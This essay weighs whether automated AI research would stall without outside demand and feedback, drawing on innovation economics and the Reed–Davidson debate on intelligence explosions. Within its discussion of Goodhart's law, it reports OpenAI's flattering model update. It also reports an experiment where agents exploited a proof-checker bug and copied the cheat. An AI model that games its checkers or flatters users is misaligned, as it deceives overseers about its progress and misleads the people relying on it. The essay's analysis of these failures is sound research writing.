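# Does automated AI research stall without real-world demand and feedback?

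## What demand and feedback do for inventors

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the science and engineering that improve AI systems. The leading AI companies already use their best models to help build the next ones. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. If machines take over enough of the work, the result could be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build still better ones. The computer scientist I. J. Good described the idea in 1964 and expected it to end in an "intelligence explosion". Experts still disagree about it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where participants broadly agreed that such an explosion is possible. Some expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems, while others expected slower progress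 that levels off much earlier.

The study of human inventors gives one reason to expect automated AI research to level off. Customers and governments pay inventors, other people's troubles give them problems to work on, and they learn where they went wrong from users and the physical world. AI systems that did research in a closed loop inside a data centre might lose much of that help. How much the loss would matter depends on what the help does, which economists were debating long before capable AI systems existed.

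### Pull and push

Demand-pull is the view that what buyers want and will pay for determines how much people invent and in which direction. Technology-push is the view that advances in knowledge determine what people invent, and that people find uses for the inventions afterwards. Hötte (2021) explains in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* that the two views differ over where inventors get their incentives and ideas, with pull theories stressing users and customers and push theories stressing research.

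Petrol is an example of demand pull. The oil industry began several decades before the car, and in the nineteenth century it sold its product for lamps. When motorists began to want fuel, refiners developed new ways of making it. Kline and Rosenberg (1986) describe this history in *An Overview of Innovation* and add that demand from the car industry probably stimulated invention in glass, rubber, steel and plastics as well.

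The laser, by contrast, came out of basic research. According to Inside Science, an assistant to Theodore Maiman, its inventor, liked to call it "a solution looking for a problem" in the 1960s. Lasers were later used at supermarket checkouts, and in 1974 one in Ohio scanned the bar code on a pack of chewing gum. Some demand for this use already existed, though. Physics World dates the idea of automating sales and stock records to the 1930s, about four decades earlier.

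Mixed cases like the scanner make it hard to say whether demand pull or technology push matters more. Kline and Rosenberg cite a tabulation of more than 1,000 successful innovations, almost three-quarters of which reportedly began from a perceived market need. This is not decisive evidence for pull, because the list contains only successes and a product nobody needed had little chance of getting onto it. Hötte tracked trade and patent citations among 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 and found support for push, but none for pull, as a driver of growth and innovation. But Hötte concedes that patents are a poor record of how people go on to use and adapt a technology. Kline and Rosenberg consider the debate somewhat artificial, since each market need that enters the process eventually leads to a new design, and each successful design changes the market. A more useful question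 is what the outside world supplies.

### Paying, choosing and correcting

An outside signal is information that the research system does not produce itself, such as sales, user complaints, field failures or physical measurements. Outside signals help an inventor in three ways. They bring in money for research, guide problem selection (deciding which problems are worth working on), and allow error correction (finding and fixing results that are wrong or do not work). A single sale can help in more than one of these ways, which is partly why people conflate them.

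A lack of money can hold up an invention even after most of the basic research is done. Chemists had largely completed the basic research on synthetic rubber before the First World War, but natural rubber stayed cheap between the wars and the synthetic kind had poor commercial prospects. The Second World War cut the natural supply, public money paid for development, and costs fell with production until peacetime buyers wanted synthetic rubber too. Economists often express the strength of such responses to demand as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 percent change in another. If patents had an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to market size, a market 10 percent larger would go with about 5 percent more patents. Jacob Schmookler's work on patents in the 1960s made this kind of comparison central to the case for demand-pull, the view that demand drives invention.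 But growing demand does not always bring more invention. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (Nemet, 2009) found that inventors filed far fewer highly cited wind-power patents just as demand created a multi-billion-dollar market.

Thomas Edison chose the wrong problem for his first invention. He built a machine that tallied votes in the US Congress almost instantly, but several congressmen told him it was the last thing they wanted. Edison resolved in his journal never again to spend time on an invention until he was sure of a market. Concorde repeated the mistake on a larger scale. It crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of a Boeing 747, but its fuel costs per passenger mile were at least 15 times as high. Both machines worked, and testing the vote counter on a bench could not have shown Edison that Congress didn't want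 it.

Boeing misjudged the size and range that airlines wanted in its 707, one of the first American commercial jets, but corrected the error quickly. Kline and Rosenberg think this speed may have done more than Boeing's early start to put the 707 ahead of its rival, the Douglas DC-8. Much of the information inventors need for such fixes is "sticky", meaning that it is hard to move from where it arises, such as a user's workplace. Lead users, who have a need before most of the market does and gain much from solving it, sometimes make the fix themselves.

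### Why invention runs in loops

Kline and Rosenberg criticized what they called the linear model of innovation, in which research leads to development, then production, then marketing. The model includes no feedback from sales figures or from the failures engineers run into along the way.

Their alternative, the "chain-linked model", has five paths. The first and central one starts from a design, often a new arrangement of known parts, and runs through testing and redesign to production and sale. The second carries feedback back along this chain, in short loops between neighbouring stages and in long ones from the market to the next round of design. The third connects the chain to science. Engineers who get stuck turn first to what people already know, and start new research only when that fails. On the fourth path, a discovery occasionally leads to a radical invention, as happened with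 semiconductors. On the fifth, inventions help science, as when the microscope made Pasteur's work possible.

Inventors need so much feedback because first versions are usually bad. In a study that Kline and Rosenberg cite, John Enos compared the savings from introducing four new oil-refining processes with the savings from improving them later. Introducing the processes cut costs by an average of 1.5 percent a year, and the later improvements cut them by considerably more. Power stations needed seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s. This improvement came from a stream of better alloys, boilers and turbines, without any sudden major change that most people could name.

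The better the theory, the less of this trial and error an inventor needs. Designers can settle a great deal on paper in fields like classical mechanics, where science predicts behaviour accurately. Science can't predict as accurately how new drugs and alloys will behave, so inventors have to make, test and redesign them, and the time each round takes becomes critical. AI research is largely similar, because researchers find out whether a training method works mostly by training a model with it. But their first test runs on a computer, and an automated researcher could run it without asking anyone outside.

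### Where outside signals enter AI research

According to Toner and colleagues, developing an AI research idea involves forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, and deciding which experiments deserve scarce computing power. Even at this early stage, a customer complaint or a rival's product can decide what researchers try next. Money matters too, because a company has to raise funds and buy or rent hardware. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

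The training run is next, and it starts with pre-training, in which a model adjusts its internal settings over weeks or months while it processes billions or trillions of examples, many of them text that people wrote. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The rewards may come from human ratings, or from automatic tests where a task has a checkable answer. The human-written text is a special kind of outside signal because it has already been collected. A system that lost all contact with the world would still have that text, but would get no more of it.

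Researchers score AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking. The only input from the outside world may have come when somebody wrote the tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often perform impressively on such tests but worse in real conditions.

The last step is deployment, which means putting the system to work for real users. Developers watch what happens, collect complaints and ratings, and use them to plan the next version. This is Kline and Rosenberg's long loop from the market back to design. Demand and feedback do all three of their jobs in this loop, since the same users pay, show what they want done, and run into the faults. A system capable of continual learning, which means learning from its work after training has ended, could make some corrections without waiting for a new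 version, but it would still need that work to learn from.

### Checkers, proxies and Goodhart's law

Automated research needs a checker, which is anything that automatically decides whether an answer is right or better, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a benchmark score. Some checkers test exactly what the researchers want. A program that verifies each step of a proof establishes that the theorem follows from its assumptions, which is all a proof has to do (whether anyone cares about the theorem is a question of problem selection). Most checkers measure a proxy, a stand-in for what people want, and a proxy becomes less reliable when a system optimises it hard. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law from the economist Charles Goodhart's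 work on monetary policy to AI benchmarks, where a score is informative only as long as it correlates with the ability it is supposed to detect.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and added a new reward to its training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Ratings are a reasonable proxy for helpfulness, but they also tend to favour agreeable answers, and the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the model. A few expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overrode them and finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version.

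An outside signal can be a proxy too, and Goodhart's law applies to it as much as to an internal benchmark. The ratings and the favourable trial results both came from real users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings were one of several changes that together tipped the balance. The wide release added more people using the model in more ways, and staff who looked at how it behaved as well as at the totals.

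A perfectly written target would not remove the problem either. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that under realistic conditions, training always produces a model that deviates somewhat from the objective its developers specified, however well they specified it.

### Closed loops, more or less

A closed loop is a research process whose problems, experiments and judgements of success all come from inside the system. Most real loops are only partly closed. AlphaZero, a game program from DeepMind, is close to fully closed. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, knowing only the rules, and learned entirely from games against itself. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and beat a world-champion program in each.

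Even AlphaZero relied on its developers to pick the three games and on DeepMind to pay for the computers. Only error correction happened entirely within the system, which was possible because the rules of a game determine who has won. AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the same method works for all three games, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

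A company with millions of customers is at the open end. For example, 500 million people used OpenAI's ChatGPT each week in April 2025, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Programs that improve code until it passes a fixed set of tests fall between the two ends, as do research agents that pursue a broad question and hand their results to human readers. It helps to judge how closed each system is for each job separately, because a laboratory can have plenty of money from investors but almost no information from users.

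### Three things "stall" can mean

A claim that isolated AI research would stall might mean that the system runs out of money, or out of problems it can still learn from, and its results stop improving even by its own measure. This would be easy to notice because its scores would stop rising.

A stall might instead mean that the system's scores on its own measure keep rising while people who try each new version find it no more useful than the last. Reed (2026) predicts this in *The Goodhart Singularity* for an AI that improves itself in isolation. Inside a fully closed loop, this would look the same as success. To detect it, someone would have to try the system outside the loop, on work that its checker had never covered.

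A stall might also mean that progress slows to the pace of outside tests, because enough of the ideas are good but they arrive faster than anyone can try them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Kline and Rosenberg, for example, mention that new contraceptives had to go through 15-year tests. An AI system that designed contraceptives much faster could pick better candidates for such a test, and might run many tests at once, but it would still have to wait 15 years for the results.

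## The argument that isolated AI research would stall, and the replies

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion think it could happen mostly inside data centres, with little need to wait for outside tests. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives the basic reason. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research, and a company with software that could do their jobs could run enough copies to match the work of millions. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI becomes far better than the best humans at every cognitive task about a year after it fully takes over coding. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a more than 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 AI could build its own successor with no human involvement.

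Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues that even full automation of AI research would not soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, across all fields. He doubts that a data centre largely cut off from the economy would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease, design drones the size of mosquitoes or manage a Fortune 500 company. This is a narrower claim than that AI research itself would stop. Reed makes an exception for coding, and he expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, through the slow and expensive work of deploying AI in the world. His argument has five steps:

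1. AI systems get good only at what they can practise.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example would not help, because for most tasks the data do not exist.
4. Simulation cannot supply the data. The system could not judge success at tasks it does not yet understand, and some of the information comes into being only when people buy, sell and vote.
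5. For most work outside coding, the data will therefore come only from deployment throughout the economy.

### Practice and missing data

Current models are good evidence that practice matters. Reed points out that the same kind of system can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and consistently lose at tic-tac-toe. He attributes this unevenness to training data. Companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in an artificial environment and a checker rewards success. At Mechanize, a start-up that builds such environments, one engineer spends about a week building each one to fix a single failure observed in a leading model.

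Models also need far more practice than people do. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of word fragments, close to a million times as much at the top of the range. Patel adds that each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers and marking schemes. One job advertisement in this industry is for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files.

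According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, AI companies hope that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach them to make progress on any open-ended problem. Reed has seen no compelling evidence that this works, and thinks the companies would have shown it by now if they had it. That inference is reasonable for today's methods, but weak for methods that automated researchers might invent.

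Reed's point about missing data depends on the difference between writing about a task and a record of someone doing it. The web is full of strategy advice for the card game Dominion, and Claude can write compellingly about the game but isn't very good at playing it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is different because the text is the work itself. He thinks the useful records are missing for most other jobs, and he is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort.

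However, "missing" data may just not have been collected yet, in which case the important question is how long that would take. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimates this in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the most direct reply to this kind of argument. If 1,000 people in the same job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of recorded experience. Many firms would hesitate to hand over the knowledge that keeps them ahead of competitors, but Davidson thinks AI companies could pay them very well for it, or train a model for each firm that only that firm could use. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of an intelligence explosion.

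Reed thinks this would take several years. In an interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. He suspects that the first round would take months and wouldn't work, and that developers would then need more time to learn how to use the recordings. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that rushing the work produces "slop" and that the supply of top experts limits it. Davidson and Reed both assume that the data come from outside the lab, but their estimates differ because they disagree about how much data a future system would need.

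### Learning more from less

Davidson expects automated researchers to solve most of the data problem by inventing a better learning algorithm. He argues that people confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. One of his examples is AlphaZero, whose method carried over from chess to Go although its networks did not. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, but people now use it to study string theory. A learning algorithm that automated researchers developed on digital tasks would therefore probably work on physical ones, even if the network they trained did not.

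These examples show that learning methods transfer, but in each one the learner also needed new experience. AlphaZero played millions of games of Go to learn Go, and engineers had to collect pictures before a transformer could learn to label them. A better algorithm would reduce the need for outside data but not eliminate it, as Davidson himself expects.

Reed doubts that an isolated lab could find such an algorithm, because it would have no realistic set of problems on which to compare candidates. Davidson replies that researchers could develop a method on coding and mathematics, then test whether it also learns tasks they had held back, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, convoluted government IT systems and a few real-world jobs. If a method handled all of those, it would be odd for it to fail completely at the next unfamiliar task. I think Davidson has the better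 argument, but it depends partly on the real-world jobs, which a fully closed loop would not have.

Patel (2025) makes a different objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finding it implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities would solve a problem that has occupied human researchers for most of a century. Larger models alone would not solve it either. The Chinchilla scaling law, a standard formula for language models, gives a model's error as a fixed minimum plus one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the data grow. The two terms are similar in size when developers balance model size and data efficiently. An infinitely large model would remove the first term, so the second could nearly double without increasing the error. Because the data term shrinks slowly, this would reduce the data needed by a factor of roughly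 ten, while Patel puts the gap in data efficiency between models and people at a factor of thousands to millions.

So the fast scenario depends on a new method of learning. We know from human brains that one is possible, but not how long automated researchers would take to find it.

### Simulation and the knowledge in markets

A lab short of real data might try to generate its own. Reed first objects that the lab could not tell good simulated practice from bad. On one well-known coding benchmark, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept, even though code is relatively easy to check. Reed asks how a future Claude could know from a test score alone that it had made its successor better at winning the US presidency.

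Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed are also sceptical of simulation. Their "big world hypothesis", summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, is that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep updating its approximations. Self-driving cars fit this view. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that the cars developed much as AlphaZero did, but over decades instead of hours, because safety and practical constraints limited how fast each version could learn.

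Reed's other objection is that some information does not exist until people act. He calls this a "Hayekian" point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, although he notes that Ludwig von Mises made it earlier. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well because nobody can gather all the knowledge it depends on. Much of that knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which steamers are about to sail half-empty. Prices let people respond to facts they have never learned. If a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know why.

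Hayek's essay is mainly about knowledge that somebody already has. Reed makes a stronger claim, that the preferences of millions of buyers are not recorded anywhere and that the market generates the signal when people choose. This is closer to a 1968 lecture in which Hayek described competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown. If Reed is right, a lab could not solve the problem by collecting more records of the past.

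The argument is strong for products whose success depends on what people choose, such as Edison's vote counter. But Edison needed only a few congressmen to correct him, not a market of millions. Hayek's planner had to direct a whole economy, whereas an AI company could look up prices, ask people what they want and sell them things. Reed's argument is also weak where success doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as when a researcher tests whether a program runs faster.

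Reed illustrates his view with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and his plans are useless about five minutes into the game. This is a good argument against relying on planning alone. But a quick learner might play well after three or four games, and an AI company could probably arrange that many. Whether it would need thousands depends again on how efficiently its system learned.

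### Learning through deployment

Patel thinks deployment will matter more than anything AI systems do in isolation. In June 2025 he described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Copies of an AI system would do jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learned on the job, so that one system would in effect be learning every job at once. That system might become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms. By December he expected such continual learning to be the main driver of progress once AI reached human level.

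He also expects diminishing returns. Each of the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal from its work, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might see almost nothing important that the others had missed. He suspects that the gains would follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in the number of copies brings the same proportional improvement. Patel uses this to argue that no single company would pull far ahead of the others. Diminishing returns also weaken the case that AI must be deployed everywhere, because a lab that could place 1,000 agents in a profession might learn much of what there was to learn.

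*AI 2027* also includes some of this learning. In a comment on Patel's June essay, one of the scenario's authors wrote that its company retrains its AI every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work, so the scenario is less isolated than the data centre Reed criticises. The author and Patel disagreed mainly about dates. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. The author gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to speed up the necessary inventions.

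### When the tests run out

Reed's argument is about skills outside AI research. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe an "evaluation problem" that could affect AI research too. A self-improving system needs frequent, precise feedback that covers general intelligence and still works once the system is better than people. Nobody yet knows how to build tests that provide such feedback quickly enough. Without them, they warn, self-improvement may "stall or degenerate".

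Once a system reaches the top of a fixed benchmark, its score can no longer guide improvement, and progress levels off. If the benchmark is flawed, the system may learn to exploit the flaw, an example of Goodhart's law. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

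Genewein and colleagues consider two remedies. AI systems could write new tests automatically, for example by having one system set problems for another, but researchers don't know how to build a manageable set of such tests that measures general intelligence. Alternatively, developers could judge a system by its contribution to an open-ended goal such as scientific progress. Such a contribution would be harder to fake, but the feedback would be sparse and slow. They leave open whether evaluation will halt progress or only slow it.

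### What a lab can measure for itself

AI research is unusual in that the lab is its own customer, so it can get internally many of the signals that a drug company gets from patients or an aircraft maker gets from airlines. If an AI system is bad at some part of the research, the company sees it fail, has experts who know what good work looks like, and can build training tasks to fix the weakness. Davidson relies on this in his reply, and Reed concedes in a footnote that Anthropic benefits from it in coding.

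Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that most progress in AI happens between ideas as important as the transformer, which arrive years apart. In between, "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again." In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. The crashes revealed the problem, and the jobs running again showed that the fix had worked, without any customer being involved.

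Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The result is weak evidence of how much faster real training would become, because the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. But a market would probably add little to this task, because a computer can time the code and check its output.

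Choosing what to work on is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest a next step for each. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. For another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic says people still decide which problems matter and which results to trust.

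Reed told Transformer that a shortage of data would slow AI research, because research taste, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computer clusters all take experience that nobody has written down. Davidson partly agrees. He thinks data bottlenecks might significantly delay the automation of AI research, and he expects two further slowdowns afterwards. First, models learned existing techniques from millions of human-written explanations, which new techniques would lack. Second, once AI surpassed the best experts, it could no longer improve by copying them. He would still be surprised if these problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

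Evidence is growing that AI speeds up work inside the labs. GovAI cites Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took similar evidence as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner and a moderate reason to expect progress to accelerate afterwards. Narayanan, a computer scientist, replies to Anthropic's figures that delegating tasks is different from making faster progress. Researchers can easily see that they are producing more, but they can often tell only in retrospect whether their field has advanced, so even a lab with excellent measurements may be optimising the wrong thing.

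Davidson's case for continued acceleration assumes that the difficulties don't grow fast enough to cancel the speedup from each new generation of AI. Suppose that three successive generations would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months to develop. If missing data made each one take 50 percent longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress would still accelerate. But if good tests became harder to build as the systems improved, so that the second generation took twice as long as it otherwise would and the third took four times as long, each generation would take 12 months. The systems would keep getting better, but there would be no explosion.

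## Patents and industry investment in the United States

Reed and Davidson are arguing about labs that do not exist yet, but economists have tried since the 1960s to measure how closely human invention follows demand, mostly by counting patents.

### Schmookler's two counts

Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for demand-pull in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), at a time when most explanations of invention stressed advances in science. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) summarises his two premises: many people can invent and turn that ability to whatever pays, and a bigger market attracts more invention. Schmookler attributed the second partly to the higher earnings from an invention in a bigger market and partly to chance, since the more work an industry does, the more often somebody with a talent for invention runs into a problem that needs solving. An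 isolated AI lab could replace the lost income with investors' money, but it could not replace these chance encounters with problems.

Schmookler's main test used patents on capital goods, the machines and equipment that an industry buys to make its products. He used the Patent Office's detailed subject codes to link each patent to the industry that would use the machine. A new loom counted towards textiles no matter who held the patent. He then compared the number of patents with how much each industry invested, for up to 23 industries in periods between 1936 and 1950. The industries included oil refining, glass, sugar, tobacco and railways.

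Investment and patents matched very closely across industries. Schmookler's r-squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that a simple relationship with another accounts for, ranged from 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. The elasticity was about 1, so an industry that invested 10 percent more than another had about 10 percent more patents on equipment for it.

Schmookler also sorted patents by the industry that made the invention, using a different sample, drawn from large corporations. In this sample, the r-squared between patents and sales was only about 0.43. The two ways of sorting give different results because about three-quarters of the inventions that businesses patent are products to sell to others.

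Schmookler explained the weaker fit by technological opportunity, meaning how much a field's existing knowledge allows inventors to do. He thought this largely determines which industries invent. Chemical and electronics firms, for example, can draw on well-developed sciences, so they make more inventions per million dollars of sales than most firms do. But he thought these firms could adapt their knowledge to many uses and chose the ones customers would pay for, so demand determined which industries they invented for.

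The equipment patents made up only 6 to 8 percent of those issued to American individuals and companies at the time, and they leaned towards old industries such as clothing, timber and paper. Between a 1963 article and the book, Schmookler dropped shoemaking, which had many patents but poorly measured investment, and added railways, which in most years had both the most investment and the most patents. These changes improved the fit considerably.

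### Scherer's retest

Scherer repeated the test on 15,112 patents that 443 large American corporations received between June 1976 and March 1977. These were 61 percent of the patents issued to US industrial corporations in that period. Four students read the printed description of every patent: an organic chemist, a chemical engineer, an electrical engineer and a generalist. They recorded which of 245 manufacturing industries had made each invention and which would use it, so Scherer could sort the same patents by either industry.

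About 7 percent of the inventions were only for consumers, and another 34 percent had uses too broad to assign to particular industries. Scherer left out both groups when he compared patents with the industries that used them, so his comparison did not test a large part of invention. The table shows how well the remaining inventions fitted.

| R-squared between | Schmookler, 1966 | Retest, 1982 | Retest, in logarithms |
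|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment patents and the user's investment | 0.85 to 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Materials patents and the user's purchases of materials | not tested | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All patents and the maker's sales | about 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| All patents and the maker's sales, allowing for technology | not tested | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Investment was still correlated with equipment patents, but much less closely than in Schmookler's sample, and the elasticity was 0.69 instead of about 1. Demand explained little of the patenting in materials. The last column uses logarithms, which compare industries by percentage differences, so a few very large industries do not dominate the result. In that column, patents fit the user's investment barely better than they fit the maker's sales (0.38 against 0.35), although Schmookler had based much of his argument on the gap between the two.

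Scherer could not tell why his figures were lower. His students may have misclassified some patents, and his data covered less than a year, which left less time for random errors to cancel out. Schmookler may also have happened to pick industries where demand was unusually important.

The bottom row of the table is the best evidence for technological opportunity. Before running any analysis, Scherer sorted the industries into seven groups by how rich he judged their knowledge to be. Adding these groups to the sales figures raised the r-squared from 0.24 to 0.81. Organic chemicals and electronics yielded several times as many patents per dollar of sales as mechanical industries, while sugar refining, weaving and cement making yielded fewer. Some of this difference may arise because some fields patent more readily than others. Car makers, for example, spent $3.55 million on research and development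 per patent, against a sample average of $588,000.

An AI lab in a field full of opportunities might therefore invent a lot for each dollar of demand. But every company in the sample had some sales, so the figures cannot show what a company with none would have done.

Demand did not always lead to invention, either. The car assembly, car parts and steel industries invested heavily but drew far fewer equipment inventions than their investment predicted. Scherer suspected that a lack of imaginative research explained the shortfall in steel. The car industry may have relied on general-purpose machine tools, which his count excluded.

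Three-quarters of the equipment patents for manufacturing were for processes that the inventing firm used itself. These firms are the closest parallel in the data to an AI lab that is its own customer. The r-squared between patents and investment was 0.44 for these in-house processes and 0.58 for equipment sold to other industries, so inventors responded to demand from inside the firm almost as closely as to demand from outside. However, the firms sold what their factories made, and without those sales they would have had little reason to invest.

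### Needs are not demand

Other support for demand-pull came from studies that asked firms how their successful innovations had started. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed the best-known of these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and concluded that many of their findings were invalid. They worried that governments would read the studies as a reason to spend less on basic research.

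Mowery and Rosenberg's main objection was that the studies confused needs with demand. People have unlimited needs, but demand in economics means how much they will buy at each price. According to Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, Mowery and Rosenberg wanted proof that demand had shifted, meaning that buyers would take more than before at the same price. People wanted to fly for centuries before anyone built an aeroplane, so the wish to fly cannot explain why aeroplanes arrived when they did. Almost every successful invention meets some need, so a study that counts needs as demand will find demand behind almost all of them.

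In a 1969 study, Sumner Myers and Donald Marquis interviewed people in firms about successful innovations and found that the primary factor was a technical opportunity in 21 percent of cases, market factors in 45 percent and manufacturing factors in 30 percent. They added the last two figures and classed three-quarters of the innovations as responses to demand. But a factory manager nearly always wants a cheaper or more reliable process, even when customers are not asking for more of the product, so the manufacturing cases are not necessarily evidence of market demand.

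John Langrish and colleagues studied British firms that had won the Queen's Award for innovation. One definition they suggested counts an innovation as "need pull" if a sales manager realises that a product needs a new property, even if no customer has offered any money. The researchers had doubts about tracing origins. When they gave one another the same facts about an innovation, they disagreed about where it had come from.

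Project SAPPHO, another study in the review, had a better design because it paired successful innovations with failures. It found that attention to users' needs, research strength and contact with outside scientists were among the four leading factors that distinguished the successes. But each pair had competed for the same market, so the study could not have included an invention with no market. Mowery and Rosenberg objected that this kind of research explains which inventions sell much better than it explains where inventions come from. They accepted that demand is necessary for innovation but denied that it is sufficient.

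This criticism weakens Schmookler's case less, because investment is money that industries actually spent. But an industry may also invest more because somebody has already invented a better machine. The timing in Scherer's data does not show whether investment or invention came first. Patents correlated best with investment in 1974, roughly when the inventors were doing the work, and Scherer suggested that companies may anticipate demand. He also tested whether growth in an industry's output was associated with more equipment patents, which is closer to the shift that Mowery and Rosenberg asked for. It was, but adding growth in output and wages raised the r-squared only from 0.54 to 0.57.

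The difference between needs and demand also matters for choosing problems in AI research. A language model's training text covers more human needs than any inventor has read about, so the model could list worthwhile problems indefinitely without any contact with customers. Working out which of them people would pay most to solve would be harder.

### Hindsight and TRACES

Chidamber and Kon noticed that a study's answer depended on its method. Studies that interviewed managers about recent projects attributed innovation to demand-pull, while studies that followed a technology over decades attributed it to technology-push. Chidamber and Kon suspect that managers prefer to credit their own reading of the market and remember a recent customer request better than older scientific work. Two American government studies from the 1960s differ in the same way.

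The Defense Department is an unusually clear source of demand because it specifies what it wants and pays for the research. In Project Hindsight, its teams compared 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment with the older systems they had replaced. They traced the innovations in each one back to events in which someone had an idea and tested it. *Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, counted 710 such events. In 61 percent of them, the researchers were aiming at a specific requirement of a weapon system. The department had paid, directly or indirectly, for 95 percent of the knowledge used, although other agencies and industry had spent about $6 billion on similar research, compared with the department's $10 billion. Only 0.3 percent of the events came from undirected science, meaning research to extend knowledge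 with no assigned problem.

Project Hindsight also found that engineers often did not know what research they needed until they started to build. For the Minuteman II missile, about 60 percent of the events came after development had begun. Development of the Lance missile, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 transport aircraft went ahead after assurances that the necessary science already existed. The assurances were wrong in all three cases because the designers had extrapolated too optimistically from their experience. Physical tests matter more than customers for correcting this kind of error, and an AI lab that trains and tests its own models would get some of that correction in its own data centre.

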